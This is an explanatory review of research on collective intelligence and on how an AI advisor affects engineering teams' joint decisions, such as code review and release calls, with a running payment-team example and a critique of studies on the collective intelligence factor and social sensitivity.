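# Collective intelligence in engineering teams with an AI advisor: when does the advice improve joint judgement?

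## What does an engineering team decide together, and what counts as an improvement?

Collective intelligence is a group's capacity to solve problems or reach judgements that its members would not manage as well alone. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) separates two ideas that the literature often conflates. The "wisdom of crowds" comes from combining independent judgements, usually by averaging them. Collective intelligence in the narrower sense comes from people talking, coordinating and reacting to one another. Some researchers measure it with a collective intelligence factor, a single score for how well a group does across many tasks.

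Engineering teams reach some decisions through discussion and others without it. Choosing a database can take a week of meetings, while two reviewers may approve a code change without talking to each other. In both cases, the team's joint judgement is the single decision or estimate it settles on after its members, and any AI, have contributed. An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends an answer while humans keep the final decision.

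### Five kinds of decision

Engineers' most common joint judgement is whether to merge a code change, meaning add it to the shared body of code. (A proposed change is called a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub and a diff at Meta.) Before the merge, colleagues inspect the change in a code review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe the purposes of code review in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*: reviewers catch defects, improve readability and suggest other designs, and engineers keep to higher standards because they know that peers will look at their code.

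In some teams, reviewers vote on a change. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) quotes reviewers choosing between +1, which one of them explained as "looks good to me, but someone else must approve", and +2, which is enough to approve the change. One reviewer felt able to give +2 because others had already given +1, so the later vote depended partly on the earlier ones. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers also have incomplete information and must decide whether the evidence in front of them is sufficient.

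Teams also estimate how many days a piece of work will take, usually before anyone has begun it, and they choose designs. Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026), in *Hidden or Formal Architects*, surveyed 54 practitioners from different companies about who makes architectural decisions, which fix a system's overall structure. In 38 of the 54 teams, nobody held the formal role of architect. Usually the group discussed the decision and someone with authority had the final say, most often a senior developer, a specialist or a technical lead. The sample is small and was partly recruited at university career fairs, but earlier interview studies found much the same arrangement.

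When a system breaks, engineers have to agree on a diagnosis. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. A small fraction cause severe incidents, which the engineers then try to trace to the change responsible, and even to specific lines of code.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release a change to users or hold it back. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta changed the way it makes this decision during "code freezes", periods such as Black Friday when an outage would be especially damaging. At first, a release engineering team decided what could go out. When there were too many changes for that team to handle, individual engineers decided instead. Experts then listed risky parts of the code to freeze, and later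 a statistical model scored each change for its chance of causing a severe fault. By 2024 the production model caught 27.9% of such faults when it blocked the riskiest 10% of changes, and the best language model the researchers tested caught about one and a half times as many. An engineer whose change the model blocked could wait, reduce the risk or appeal to a manager.

For example, a team of four runs the payment service of an online shop. One engineer has written a change that makes the service retry a card payment when the bank doesn't answer. A second has reviewed it. A third is on call this weekend and will have to fix whatever breaks. The fourth leads the team and has the final say if the others disagree. It is Thursday afternoon, the tests pass, and an AI advisor that has read the code and the test results recommends releasing. The team can release now or hold the change until Monday.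 Releasing is the right decision if the retry works without charging any customers twice.

### Which answers can a team check?

Psychologists who study groups call a problem "demonstrable" if people who failed to solve it can still recognise the right answer when they see it. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, ran an experiment that isolates this property. Online participants got one of two puzzles drawn on a network of points. One asked for a closed route that visits every point once, which anyone can verify by tracing it. The other asked for the winning move in a strategy game, which is hard to verify because it means thinking through every reply. The hard versions were about equally difficult, with fewer than one in five participants solving each.

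The difference came afterwards, when participants saw a correct and an incorrect solution. Of those who had failed to solve the puzzle, 88% accepted the correct route but only 36% accepted the correct move. They rejected the wrong route 94% of the time and the wrong move 45% of the time. When Amir and colleagues simulated majority votes from these figures, performance on the route kept improving as groups grew. On the game, it peaked at twelve members and then declined, since most of the people the simulation added could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. The participants never talked to each other, and discussion might have helped. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one member who knows the answer is enough.

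Engineering decisions span this whole range. Unlike the puzzles, many of them have to be made when nobody has the information that would settle the matter.

| Joint judgement | When the team can check it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Merging a code change | Within minutes, for behaviour that a test covers | Faults outside the tests; the cost of later maintenance |
| Diagnosing an outage | Within minutes or hours, by undoing the suspected change | A second cause that happened to go quiet |
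| Releasing or holding | Hours or days after a release | What would have happened, if the team held |
| Estimating effort | When the work is finished | Whether the estimate itself changed the pace |
| Choosing a design | After months or years | How the rejected design would have fared |

An AI advisor's fix for a failing test is easy to check. The engineers run the test again, and they lose a few minutes if the fix was bad. They can't check advice on an architecture choice this way, so they have to decide how far to trust the advisor. The payment team's decision is somewhere in between. If the four release the change, they'll probably know by Saturday whether customers are being charged twice. If they hold it and rewrite it on Monday, they may never find out whether the AI was right on Thursday, and then neither they nor anyone counting the AI's successes can learn from the case.

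### Four places where an AI can enter

The same recommendation can reach a team by different routes, the least visible of which is private advice to one member. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that research on AI-assisted decisions began with this arrangement, in which the system gave recommendations and reasons to an individual who kept the final authority. If the reviewer on the payment team asks an AI assistant about the change before the meeting and then says "I think it's fine," the other three hear a colleague's opinion and can't tell how much of it came from the assistant.

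An AI can also contribute to the discussion with a recommendation that everybody sees. For example, every review by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). That assessment alone does not count toward the approvals that a merge requires, but it can still influence the discussion. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) warns that an AI's summary, once visible to a group, can become the "official" framing and anchor what people treat as important.

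A separate vote differs from advice because it counts whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. On GitHub, administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number, though this option is off by default. Claude Code Docs' *Claude Approvals* describes a similar tool from Anthropic, in which a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where the AI model Claude may approve. For example, changes to billing code might need approval from two people, while changes to test data might need approval from one person once an automated review passes. The documentation warns that, under some settings, a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it.

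The last of the four places is facilitation, where the AI guides a group's discussion without recommending an answer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports an experiment that limited a language model to this role so that the group would feel that the decision was its own. On the payment team, a facilitator would offer no view on the release. If the on-call engineer hadn't spoken, it might ask what she has seen in recent incidents.

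Full delegation goes beyond all four and leaves no joint judgement. Meta now delegates part of its code review this way. Adams and colleagues report that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI coding agents, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that combines a risk score, an AI reviewer and automatic checks, and has merged more than 331,000 changes. Engineers later undid those changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so these figures don't show whether it judges better than a human reviewer would.

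### Two standards for an improvement

Suppose the payment team makes the right call on 80 of 100 releases when it decides alone, and on 83 when it has the AI's advice. The AI alone would be right on 85. Whether the AI helped depends on whether we compare the advised team with the team alone or with the AI alone.

With the AI's advice, our team decides correctly 83% of the time, compared with 80% on its own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this augmentation, meaning that humans with AI do better than the same humans without it. But always following the AI would have given the correct decision 85% of the time. The combination therefore lacks synergy, which requires humans with AI to do better than both the humans alone and the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*,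 write the same definition as two conditions, that the final decision must be right more often than the AI's and more often than the human's.

The right standard depends on whether the team could leave the decision to the AI. If law, safety rules or company policy require people to sign off on every release, it can't, and augmentation is the sensible test. If the team can delegate, a team that scores 83% has to justify making the decision itself. Accuracy may not be its only justification, because someone has to answer for the double charges, and a team that stops making decisions may lose the ability to make them.

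Experiments have produced both outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%, so the combination beat both. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI, but this is a hypothesis, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

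The 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of human or AI alone. The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers, nearly all of them new and all on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, against 1,955 for the first, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. Results also varied so widely between experiments that neither average is a good predictor of how a particular team will do.

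For an engineering team, the "humans alone" baseline also has to be the same team without the AI. If a study compared four engineers and an AI with one engineer working alone, the AI would get credit for whatever the other three engineers contributed.

### Why shared errors survive

Combining opinions helps because people make different mistakes. Suppose the retry feature will take 20 days to build, and the four engineers guess 15, 18, 23 and 26. The average is 20.5, because the low guesses offset the high ones. If all four forget that the work includes an eight-day database migration, their guesses become 7, 10, 15 and 18, and the average drops to 12.5. Averaging still offsets their individual errors, but it doesn't restore the missing eight days, and neither would adding a fifth engineer who also forgot the migration.

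Yes-or-no decisions work the same way. In the invented example, the team alone is wrong on 20 releases in 100 and the AI on 15. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about three releases. On the other 97, at least one of them has the right answer, and the problem is to recognise it. If instead the AI's 15 errors all fall among the team's 20, both are wrong on 15 releases, and the team cannot beat the AI's own 85% however it weighs the AI's opinion against its own. Error correlation is the degree to which judges err on the same cases and in the same direction, and two accuracy scores alone don't show it.

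Programmers who work separately don't necessarily fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without contact, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 115. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

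Adding a second AI model may bring less independence than a team expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Humans and AI can complement each other better than two models do. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues pooled the diagnoses of physicians and language models by a weighted vote, and the mixed groups beat groups of only physicians or only models. When a model missed the correct diagnosis entirely, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases. The models date from around 2024, and today's would presumably miss fewer diagnoses.

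On the payment team, the author, the reviewer and the AI all worked from the same description of how the bank's system behaves. If that description leaves out that the bank sometimes takes the money and then fails to reply, all three will recommend releasing, and their agreement will be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The on-call engineer, who has spent nights reading the bank's actual responses, may well make mistakes too, but they are less likely to be the same ones.

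## Why do some human groups decide better than others?

Averaging and voting work even when people never speak to each other. Most engineering teams talk before they decide, however, and two teams with equally capable members can get very different results from their discussions. On the payment team, the on-call engineer knows how the bank behaves under heavy load. She might tell the others, or she might assume they have already thought of it. If she mentions it only briefly, somebody might ask her to go on, or the conversation might move to the next item. Since 2010, psychologists have tried to measure how well groups work together across many kinds of task, and to find out what the better groups have in common.

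### One score for a whole group

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman documented this pattern in 1904, and researchers call the shared ability general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They reasoned that if groups that are good at one task are usually good at others, then a group also has a general ability, which they called the collective intelligence factor, or c.

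*Collective Intelligence as a Central Characteristic of Small Groups*, co-written by Chabris, describes two studies of 699 people randomly assigned to 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked face to face for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, agreed on a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Then each group played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and a broader set of tasks, ending with an architectural design task modelled on a complex research and development problem. The participants included non-students, and in the first study their average age was 32 and the oldest was 66.

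The researchers used correlations to test whether groups that scored well on one task also scored well on others. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one score does not help predict the other. In the first study, the average correlation across the ten possible pairs of tasks was .28. A group that beat most others at visual puzzles was therefore somewhat more likely to beat them at planning a shopping trip.

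Factor analysis turns these correlations into a single score, c, which is the weighted average of the task scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between groups. The square of a task's correlation with c is the share of the differences on that task that c captures. In the first study, the correlations were .86 for the visual puzzles (74% when squared), .80 for typing (64%), .66 for the shopping trip (44%), .42 for the moral judgement (18%) and .38 for brainstorming (14%). The squares average 43%, which is the figure people usually quote for c. The second study gave 44%. In both studies, the next-best factor captured less than half as much. The first factor in tests of individual intelligence typically captures 30% to 50%, so groups seemed to behave like individuals in this respect.

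But 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because the best factor would capture at least 20% of the differences even if the five tasks were unrelated. It could do so just by matching one of the tasks. When Woolley and colleagues used a stricter method, which tries to leave out whatever is peculiar to a single task, the figures fell to 31% and 35%. These figures are also averages across tasks that vary widely, since c is a good predictor of how well a group solves visual puzzles but a very weak predictor of how well it brainstorms.

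A score like this is useful mainly if it predicts how a group will do on a new task. The correlation between c and performance in the later game of checkers was .52, while neither the members' average intelligence nor that of the most intelligent member predicted the result reliably. Woolley and colleagues also gave the design task, which is closer to engineering, to 63 people working alone, and their intelligence had a correlation of .33 with their performance. When groups did the same task, the correlation with average intelligence was only .18, which could have been chance, and c was the better predictor.

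Members of groups with a high c may also adjust to each other faster. Chabris describes a game that 98 teams played over ten rounds for real money. Players had to coordinate without discussing it, and each player's earnings depended partly on the lowest choice anyone in the team made. High-c teams earned no more than the others in the first round, but their earnings then rose faster. Differences in average intelligence did not fully explain this.

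The c score ranks groups against other groups, so none of this shows that a high-c group does better than its best member would have alone. A team with a high c could still sometimes talk its one expert out of the right answer.

### Social sensitivity and turn-taking

Woolley and colleagues then looked for what the better groups had in common. Groups that were more cohesive, more motivated or more satisfied with their work did not have a higher c.

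Groups whose members had higher average social sensitivity tended to have higher collective intelligence, with a correlation of .26. Social sensitivity is skill at inferring what others think or feel, and researchers measure it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. The test has 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each one, the participant picks one of four words, such as playful, comforting, irritated or bored, so guessing gives about nine correct answers.

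The share of women in a group correlated with c at .23, mostly because women scored higher than men on the eyes test. Members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with c, at .15, when the researchers combined both studies. The strongest correlation, at −.41, was with how much the number of speaking turns varied between members, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have a lower c. This result rests on less data than the others because it comes only from groups whose members wore sensor badges that recorded who was speaking.

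If we pick two groups at random and scores follow a bell curve, the group with the higher average on the eyes test will also have the higher c about 58 times in 100. The figure is 55 for average intelligence and 63 for evenly shared speaking turns, compared with 50 by chance. These advantages matter when choosing among hundreds of teams, but they are little help in predicting how any one team will do.

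They are also only correlations, because nobody changed people's social sensitivity, or made them take equal turns, and then measured c. The researchers formed the groups at random, so good groups can't have attracted sensitive people. But socially sensitive people may have larger vocabularies or try harder in a laboratory, and that could explain their groups' results. Poor performance could even lead to unequal turns, because when a group is stuck, some members may give up and leave the talking to whoever still has ideas.

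### Groups that communicate by text or video

Engineers make many of their decisions in writing, in review comments and chat channels, where they can't see each other's faces. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, tested whether social sensitivity still matters when people can't see each other. They randomly assigned 68 groups of four to one of two arrangements. Some groups sat around a table and talked. In the others, members sat in a large room among people from other groups, didn't know who their partners were and could communicate only by text chat. All the groups spent just over an hour on laptop tasks, including sudoku, word puzzles, brainstorming, typing and memory tests.

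A general factor, c, appeared in both arrangements, accounting for 49% of the differences between the face-to-face groups and 41% between the text groups. The eyes test predicted c about equally well in the two, with correlations of .53 and .55. Leaving out two groups with unusually low scores on the eyes test lowered both correlations only slightly, to just under .5.

The test is about eyes, but it also predicts how people do in a text chat. Engel and colleagues conclude that it measures a broader skill at working out what others have in mind, including what they imply but don't say. On the payment team, the on-call engineer might type "I guess that's fine" under the proposal to release on Thursday. One colleague might take this as agreement, while another notices the "I guess" and asks what's bothering her. The skill could plausibly help in this way, though the experiment didn't trace any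 such moments.

Groups that communicated more had a higher c in both arrangements, and groups dominated by one or two people had a lower one. Sensitive groups also tended to communicate more, and text groups with higher scores on the eyes test shared the typing more evenly. When Engel and colleagues analysed the amount of communication, how evenly people contributed and eyes test scores together, evenness no longer made a significant difference. Part of the advantage of even turn-taking may therefore come from the sensitivity of the people who take turns.

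A team's average score can hide large differences between its members. In *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, Meslec, Aggarwal and Curseu (2016) asked whether having one very perceptive member matters more than having no very unperceptive members. They studied 30 groups of students at a Dutch university, who worked by text chat. The least sensitive member's score correlated with c at .52, compared with .48 for the group's average and .41 for the most sensitive member's score. The researchers believe a perceptive member can't make up for an unperceptive one, because one person who misses the signals disrupts the whole group's coordination.

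The title makes a stronger claim than 30 groups can support. In a sample this small, a correlation of .52 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .2 to .75, so the order of the three figures could easily be due to chance. One supporting analysis is also hard to reconcile with the rest. In it, the average score of everyone except the least sensitive member had practically no relation to c. If that were right, the whole group's average should have correlated with c at no more than about .16, but the correlation was .48.

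Meslec and colleagues also had each group take the eyes test together, after the members had taken it alone. The groups got 29 of the 36 photographs right on average, while their best members had averaged 25 alone. Seeing the photographs a second time must have helped, but discussion doesn't seem to have hurt, even though nobody can prove that the eyes in a picture are irritated rather than bored.

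Video calls restore some of the cues that text removes. *Speaking out of turn* (Tomprou, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared 50 pairs who could see and hear each other from separate rooms with 49 pairs who could only hear each other. Video made no significant difference to c, but it made turn-taking less equal. Partners differed by an average of 26 speaking turns with video and 9 without. Turns in a pair mostly alternate, so the gap grows when the same person speaks again after a silence.

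In pairs with a larger gap, the pitch and quality of the partners' voices also moved together less closely, and pairs with less closely matched voices had a lower c. From these links, Tomprou and colleagues infer that video can harm collective intelligence indirectly, by letting one partner dominate.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to an experiment on turn-taking, because the researchers switched the video on or off and turn-taking changed as a result. Yet c hardly changed. The direct correlation between unequal turns and c was only −.13, which could be chance. The researchers also lost 47 of their 146 pairs to faulty sound recordings, and 37 of those were pairs with video. Pairs who talked more had a lower c, the opposite of what Engel and colleagues had found, so the two studies together don't support a rule such as "teams should talk more".

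### Is it really one ability?

The critics of Woolley's group also disagree with each other. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that c, the general factor, had too little support. On many of the tasks, c explained only a small part of the differences between groups. They also gave two reasons why the correlations between tasks might be too high.

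Two things other than a general group ability could explain why groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others. First, some groups may not have tried. A bored group will score badly on everything, and a few such groups are enough to make unrelated tasks look related. Second, all of a group's scores come from the same few people. If one member types fast and knows a lot of words, her group will do well on several tasks. The World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) reports Credé's view that groups are too complex for one general factor, and that leadership, communication and decision-making skills each affect how a team performs.

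In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to each task. They also argued that the data don't support the idea that effort or individual ability had inflated the correlations, though they agreed that the measures need to improve. Their first point is reasonable, because tests of individual intelligence show the same unevenness. In an example from Chabris, 111 people took seven mental tests, and the general factor captured 36% of the differences even though some pairs of tests did not correlate at all. The argument that individual ability inflated the correlations is harder to dismiss, and other researchers have taken it further.

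Bates and Gupta accept that there is a general factor but attribute it to the individual members. In *Smart groups of smart people*, they report three new studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences in group performance. If they are right, the way to get a smart team is to hire smart people, and c is an indirect measure of the members' intelligence.

Some researchers find that members' intelligence barely matters to a group's performance and others that it explains nearly all of it, probably in part because they use different tests. In *High-performing teams* (2024), Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave 85 Australian students an IQ test, then had them work in 29 groups. Members' average IQ correlated at .69 with the group's score on visual puzzles, which were also part of the IQ test, but at only .24 with its total score across all tasks. So individual intelligence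 looks important when the group's task resembles the individual test, and much less important when the group has to brainstorm or remember a film. Rowe and colleagues add that most tasks in this research are things a person could do alone, such as sudoku or typing numbers. This makes it hard to tell how much of a group's score comes from working as a group.

The largest analysis came from Woolley's side. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. The collaboration process, or how members worked together, predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill and then group composition, including the share of women. The result for skill conflicts with popular accounts, which often say that members' intelligence doesn't matter.

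The analysis has two weaknesses. First, Rowe and colleagues point out that all 22 studies used the same online set of tasks from Woolley's group, and that the analysis left out published studies that used other tests. Most of those studies reached different conclusions. Second, researchers have to observe a group's process while the group is working, and people cooperate more easily when things are going well, so good process may partly be a result of success.

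An earlier review led by Rowe, which included studies from outside Woolley's group, found that c predicted performance on later tasks with a correlation of .26, half the .52 found in the first study. The correlation for individual IQ was .06, but that figure came from only five samples. Seven of the review's 19 samples came from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. None of these researchers fully reproduced the factor, while everyone in Woolley's network did. This does not necessarily mean that anyone did anything wrong, since the two sets of researchers used different tasks and the independent samples were small. Still, 22 studies of one laboratory's test deserve less weight than 22 studies of tests from many laboratories.

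For comparison, individual intelligence correlates modestly with performance in ordinary teams. Rowe and colleagues cite a correlation of .31 from earlier meta-analyses, and Engel and colleagues cite one of .14 for teams in real workplaces.

### Puzzles and open-ended decisions

Engel and colleagues found a general factor in groups that used text chat. Two years later, *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found none in groups that communicated by computer. Barlow and Dennis advised managers not to assume that a virtual group that does well on one type of task will do well on another.

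Both results could be right, because the groups did different things. Engel's groups spent much of their time on puzzles, typing and memory. Barlow and Dennis had theirs suggest ways to attract tourists to a town, choose between college applicants and plan a shopping trip. Rowe and colleagues describe a later review of the field that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning. For ill-structured tasks, which involve planning, creativity, conflict or mixed motives, it found several. The 2010 data fit this pattern, since c accounted for 74% of the differences on visual puzzles but only 18% on moral judgement and 14% on brainstorming.

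For engineers, finding out why a test fails is a fairly well-structured task. Choosing between two architectures is more like choosing among the college applicants, because there are several goals and people weigh them differently. If the review is right, a team that is excellent at tracking down bugs may be no better than average at choosing designs, and a manager can learn little about its design choices by watching it debug. The payment team's decision involves both kinds of task. Working out whether the retry code works is close to solving a puzzle, but how much risk to take on a weekend depends partly on who will have to get up at night.

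The 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues casts doubt on a single factor even for tasks that resemble ordinary intelligence tests. Two factors described the results from their 29 groups better than one. The first covered puzzles, brainstorming and memory, and the second covered vocabulary, much as psychologists separate quick reasoning from accumulated knowledge in individuals. But neither model fit the data well. On a common fit index, where researchers usually want at least .90, the two-factor model scored .83 and the one-factor model scored .69.

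They also tested whether group scores predict other outcomes. Each group imagined being stranded on the moon and ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. The group's total score on the earlier tasks did not predict how close it came to the experts' ranking. Later, 30 of the students sent in their grades for group assignments at university. The group score predicted these grades, with a correlation of .47, but so did the student's own IQ, at .40.

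None of the three traits from 2010 had a statistically significant relationship with the groups' total scores. Rowe and colleagues read this as evidence that social sensitivity, turn-taking and the share of women have little or nothing to do with collective intelligence. Their data don't support that conclusion for social sensitivity.

Their correlation with the eyes test was .27, almost the same as the .26 of 2010. A study of 29 groups will detect a true correlation of that size only about one time in four, so a non-significant result was likely. Contrary to the 2010 results, groups with less equal turns and groups with fewer women scored slightly higher, though these differences could also be chance.

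### What an engineering team can rely on

The table shows the results for the three traits side by side. A positive number in the eyes-test column means that more sensitive groups did better. A negative number under unequal talking means that groups that shared the talking more evenly did better.

| Study | Groups | Communication | Eyes test | Unequal talking | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
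| Woolley and colleagues | 192, fewer for talking | Face to face | .26 | −.41 | .23 |
| Engel and colleagues | 32 | Face to face | .53 | −.30 | .20 |
| Engel and colleagues | 36 | Text | .55 | −.41 | .41 |
| Meslec and colleagues | 30 | Text | .48 | not reported | not reported |
| Tomprou and colleagues | 99 pairs | Audio or video | .33 | −.13 | .15 |
| Rowe and colleagues | 29 | Face to face | .27 | .19 | −.17 |

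The result for social sensitivity is the firmest. The correlation is positive in every row, including the one from researchers who set out to test Woolley's claims and rejected most of them. It also holds whether people talk, type or use video. Teams whose members read each other well probably tend to make somewhat better decisions than teams whose members don't.

We can't say how much of this is social skill. The eyes test asks people to choose between words for subtle states of mind, which takes vocabulary as well as perceptiveness. In Rowe and colleagues' groups, average scores on the eyes test and the IQ test correlated at .35. That figure comes from only 29 groups and could be due to chance, but Engel, Meslec, Tomprou and their respective colleagues don't report their participants' intelligence, so their results can't settle the question.

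Turn-taking equality is a weaker basis for advice. Some researchers measured it by counting turns, and others by adding up speaking time or typed words. The correlations range from −.41 to .19, and when video made turns less equal, c did not change significantly. There is no good evidence that equal turns alone improve decisions. It's still sensible to notice when one person does all the talking, because the others may know something. But if the on-call engineer is the only one who has seen the bank fail, the payment team should probably let her talk for longer than the rest.

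The share of women predicts c mainly through members' scores on the eyes test, so it adds little once we know those scores. The idea that the least sensitive member holds a group back is worth testing in a larger study. Groups do differ in how well they handle a range of well-structured tasks, but the evidence doesn't justify using one score to predict how well an engineering team will handle architecture, estimates and releases.

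Even with a reliable score, a team wouldn't know what to fix. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) model collective intelligence as memory, attention and reasoning. A group's memory includes knowing who knows what. Attention concerns what people are working on and whether they look at the right thing at the right time. Reasoning concerns how they weigh their goals and decide what to do.

The payment team could fail in any of these three ways. They may all forget that the on-call engineer handled the last bank outage, so nobody asks her. They may remember but spend the meeting on the wording of an error message. Or they may hear her out but still disagree, without noticing, about whether a lost sale is worse than a double charge. All three failures could lead to the same bad release on Thursday, but they need different remedies. Giving the on-call engineer more time to speak would help with the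 first but not the third.

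## What does that research predict when one voice is an AI?

The studies of human groups included only people, so applying them to a team with an AI advisor means assuming that what holds for a person also holds for software. On that assumption, they suggest that adding an AI advisor should make a team's joint judgement worse. Groups tend to do better when their members read each other well and, less certainly, when they share the talking. An AI advisor doesn't read people the way a colleague does, and it can write more than everyone else put together.

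### Whose turns count?

Suppose the four engineers on the payment team discuss Thursday's release in a chat channel and write 25 messages each, so their turn-taking is perfectly equal. Then the team adds an AI advisor that answers every message, writing 100 messages, or half of the total. If only the engineers count, the turns are still equal. If the AI counts as a fifth member, the average is 40 messages, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the counts lie from their average, rises from 0 to 30. Relative to the average, that is about as uneven as a four-person meeting in which one person sends 58% of the messages and the others send 14% each.

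Woolley and colleagues didn't have to define a member, because it was obvious who the members were. It isn't obvious whether an AI is one, and Cui and Yasseri expect its role in groups to range from an assistive tool to a participating member. Frequent messages alone don't mean that an AI dominates the conversation, since nobody would say that of a compiler, which also sends engineers a message after every change.

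One possible reason unequal talking would do harm is that a dominant speaker uses up the time in which others would have shared what they know. If so, the AI's 100 messages matter only if they lead the engineers to write less. For example, the on-call engineer might write five messages instead of 25 because the AI has already answered everybody's questions, and the team may then never hear about the bank. Little changes if she still writes 25 and the others skim the AI's replies.

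An AI's share of the talk is a poor guide to its influence, although groups may also give too much weight to whoever talks most. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) had ten pairs of English teachers rank three student essays together with an AI that had an equal vote. A model trained on about a thousand essays supplied the AI's scores, and a hidden researcher chose when it spoke and which of its prepared answers it gave. The AI took little part in the discussion, and one teacher felt it had "no presence". Yet nine of the ten groups finished with the ranking the AI had proposed at the start.

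This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Nine of the 20 teachers had already reached the AI's ranking independently, so that ranking started with a majority in eight of the ten groups, counting the AI. The study also had no groups without an AI for comparison. In seven groups, one teacher disagreed with both the AI and the other teacher, and five of those seven came to agree with them. They often credited their colleague's arguments, though one said that she doubted herself when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. An AI may therefore tip a decision just by agreeing with one member, which a count of turns would not show.

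So the human results justify, at most, a weak prediction about the engineers' turns and none about the AI's.

### Is the AI the least sensitive member?

Meslec and colleagues suggested that the least socially sensitive member holds a group back by disrupting everyone's coordination. If so, an AI that misses every social signal should do a lot of damage. But AI models score higher than most people on the test these researchers used.

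Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave the eyes test to 51 adults and to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released that year. The model did significantly better. The test's photographs and answers might have been in its training data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer version, published after that data ended. GPT-4o also did better than the 400 adults who took the newer version.

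Tests that use written stories give the same result. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests to six models. In one item, a colleague starts crying as he tells you he has lost his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The test-taker picks the best of five responses. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), large models also did better than people on tests of recognising what others feel, though small models did much worse.

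These scores can't mean the same thing for an AI as for a person. If they did, adding GPT-4o to a team's chat would raise the members' average, and so the team's predicted performance, even if the model never wrote a word. The eyes test is useful for people because those who can name the feeling in a photograph also tend to have other skills, such as noticing that a colleague has gone quiet. Nobody has shown that the same skills go together in an AI. Even for people the link is weak. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) say the test typically explains about 3% of the variation.

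GPT-4o seems to judge the photographs differently from people. When Strachan and colleagues turned them upside down, people's accuracy fell by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than half. On the newer test, the model did worse than random guessing when the photographs were upside down. It also tended to give the same wrong answer each time, while people's mistakes were more scattered. Asking such a model again is therefore no substitute for asking a second colleague.

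The prediction may not apply at all to an AI that engineers consult only as a tool. A test suite has no social sensitivity, but this doesn't disrupt a team's coordination, because nobody expects it to notice social cues. If the reviewer asks an AI whether a line of code can run twice and gets a wrong answer, the harm comes from the error rather than from the AI's social insensitivity.

### Recognising a state of mind and using it

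Theory of mind is the ability to track what another party knows, believes and wants. A person who has it can recognise what a colleague doesn't know and plan around that gap. AI models have been worse at planning around such gaps than at recognising them.

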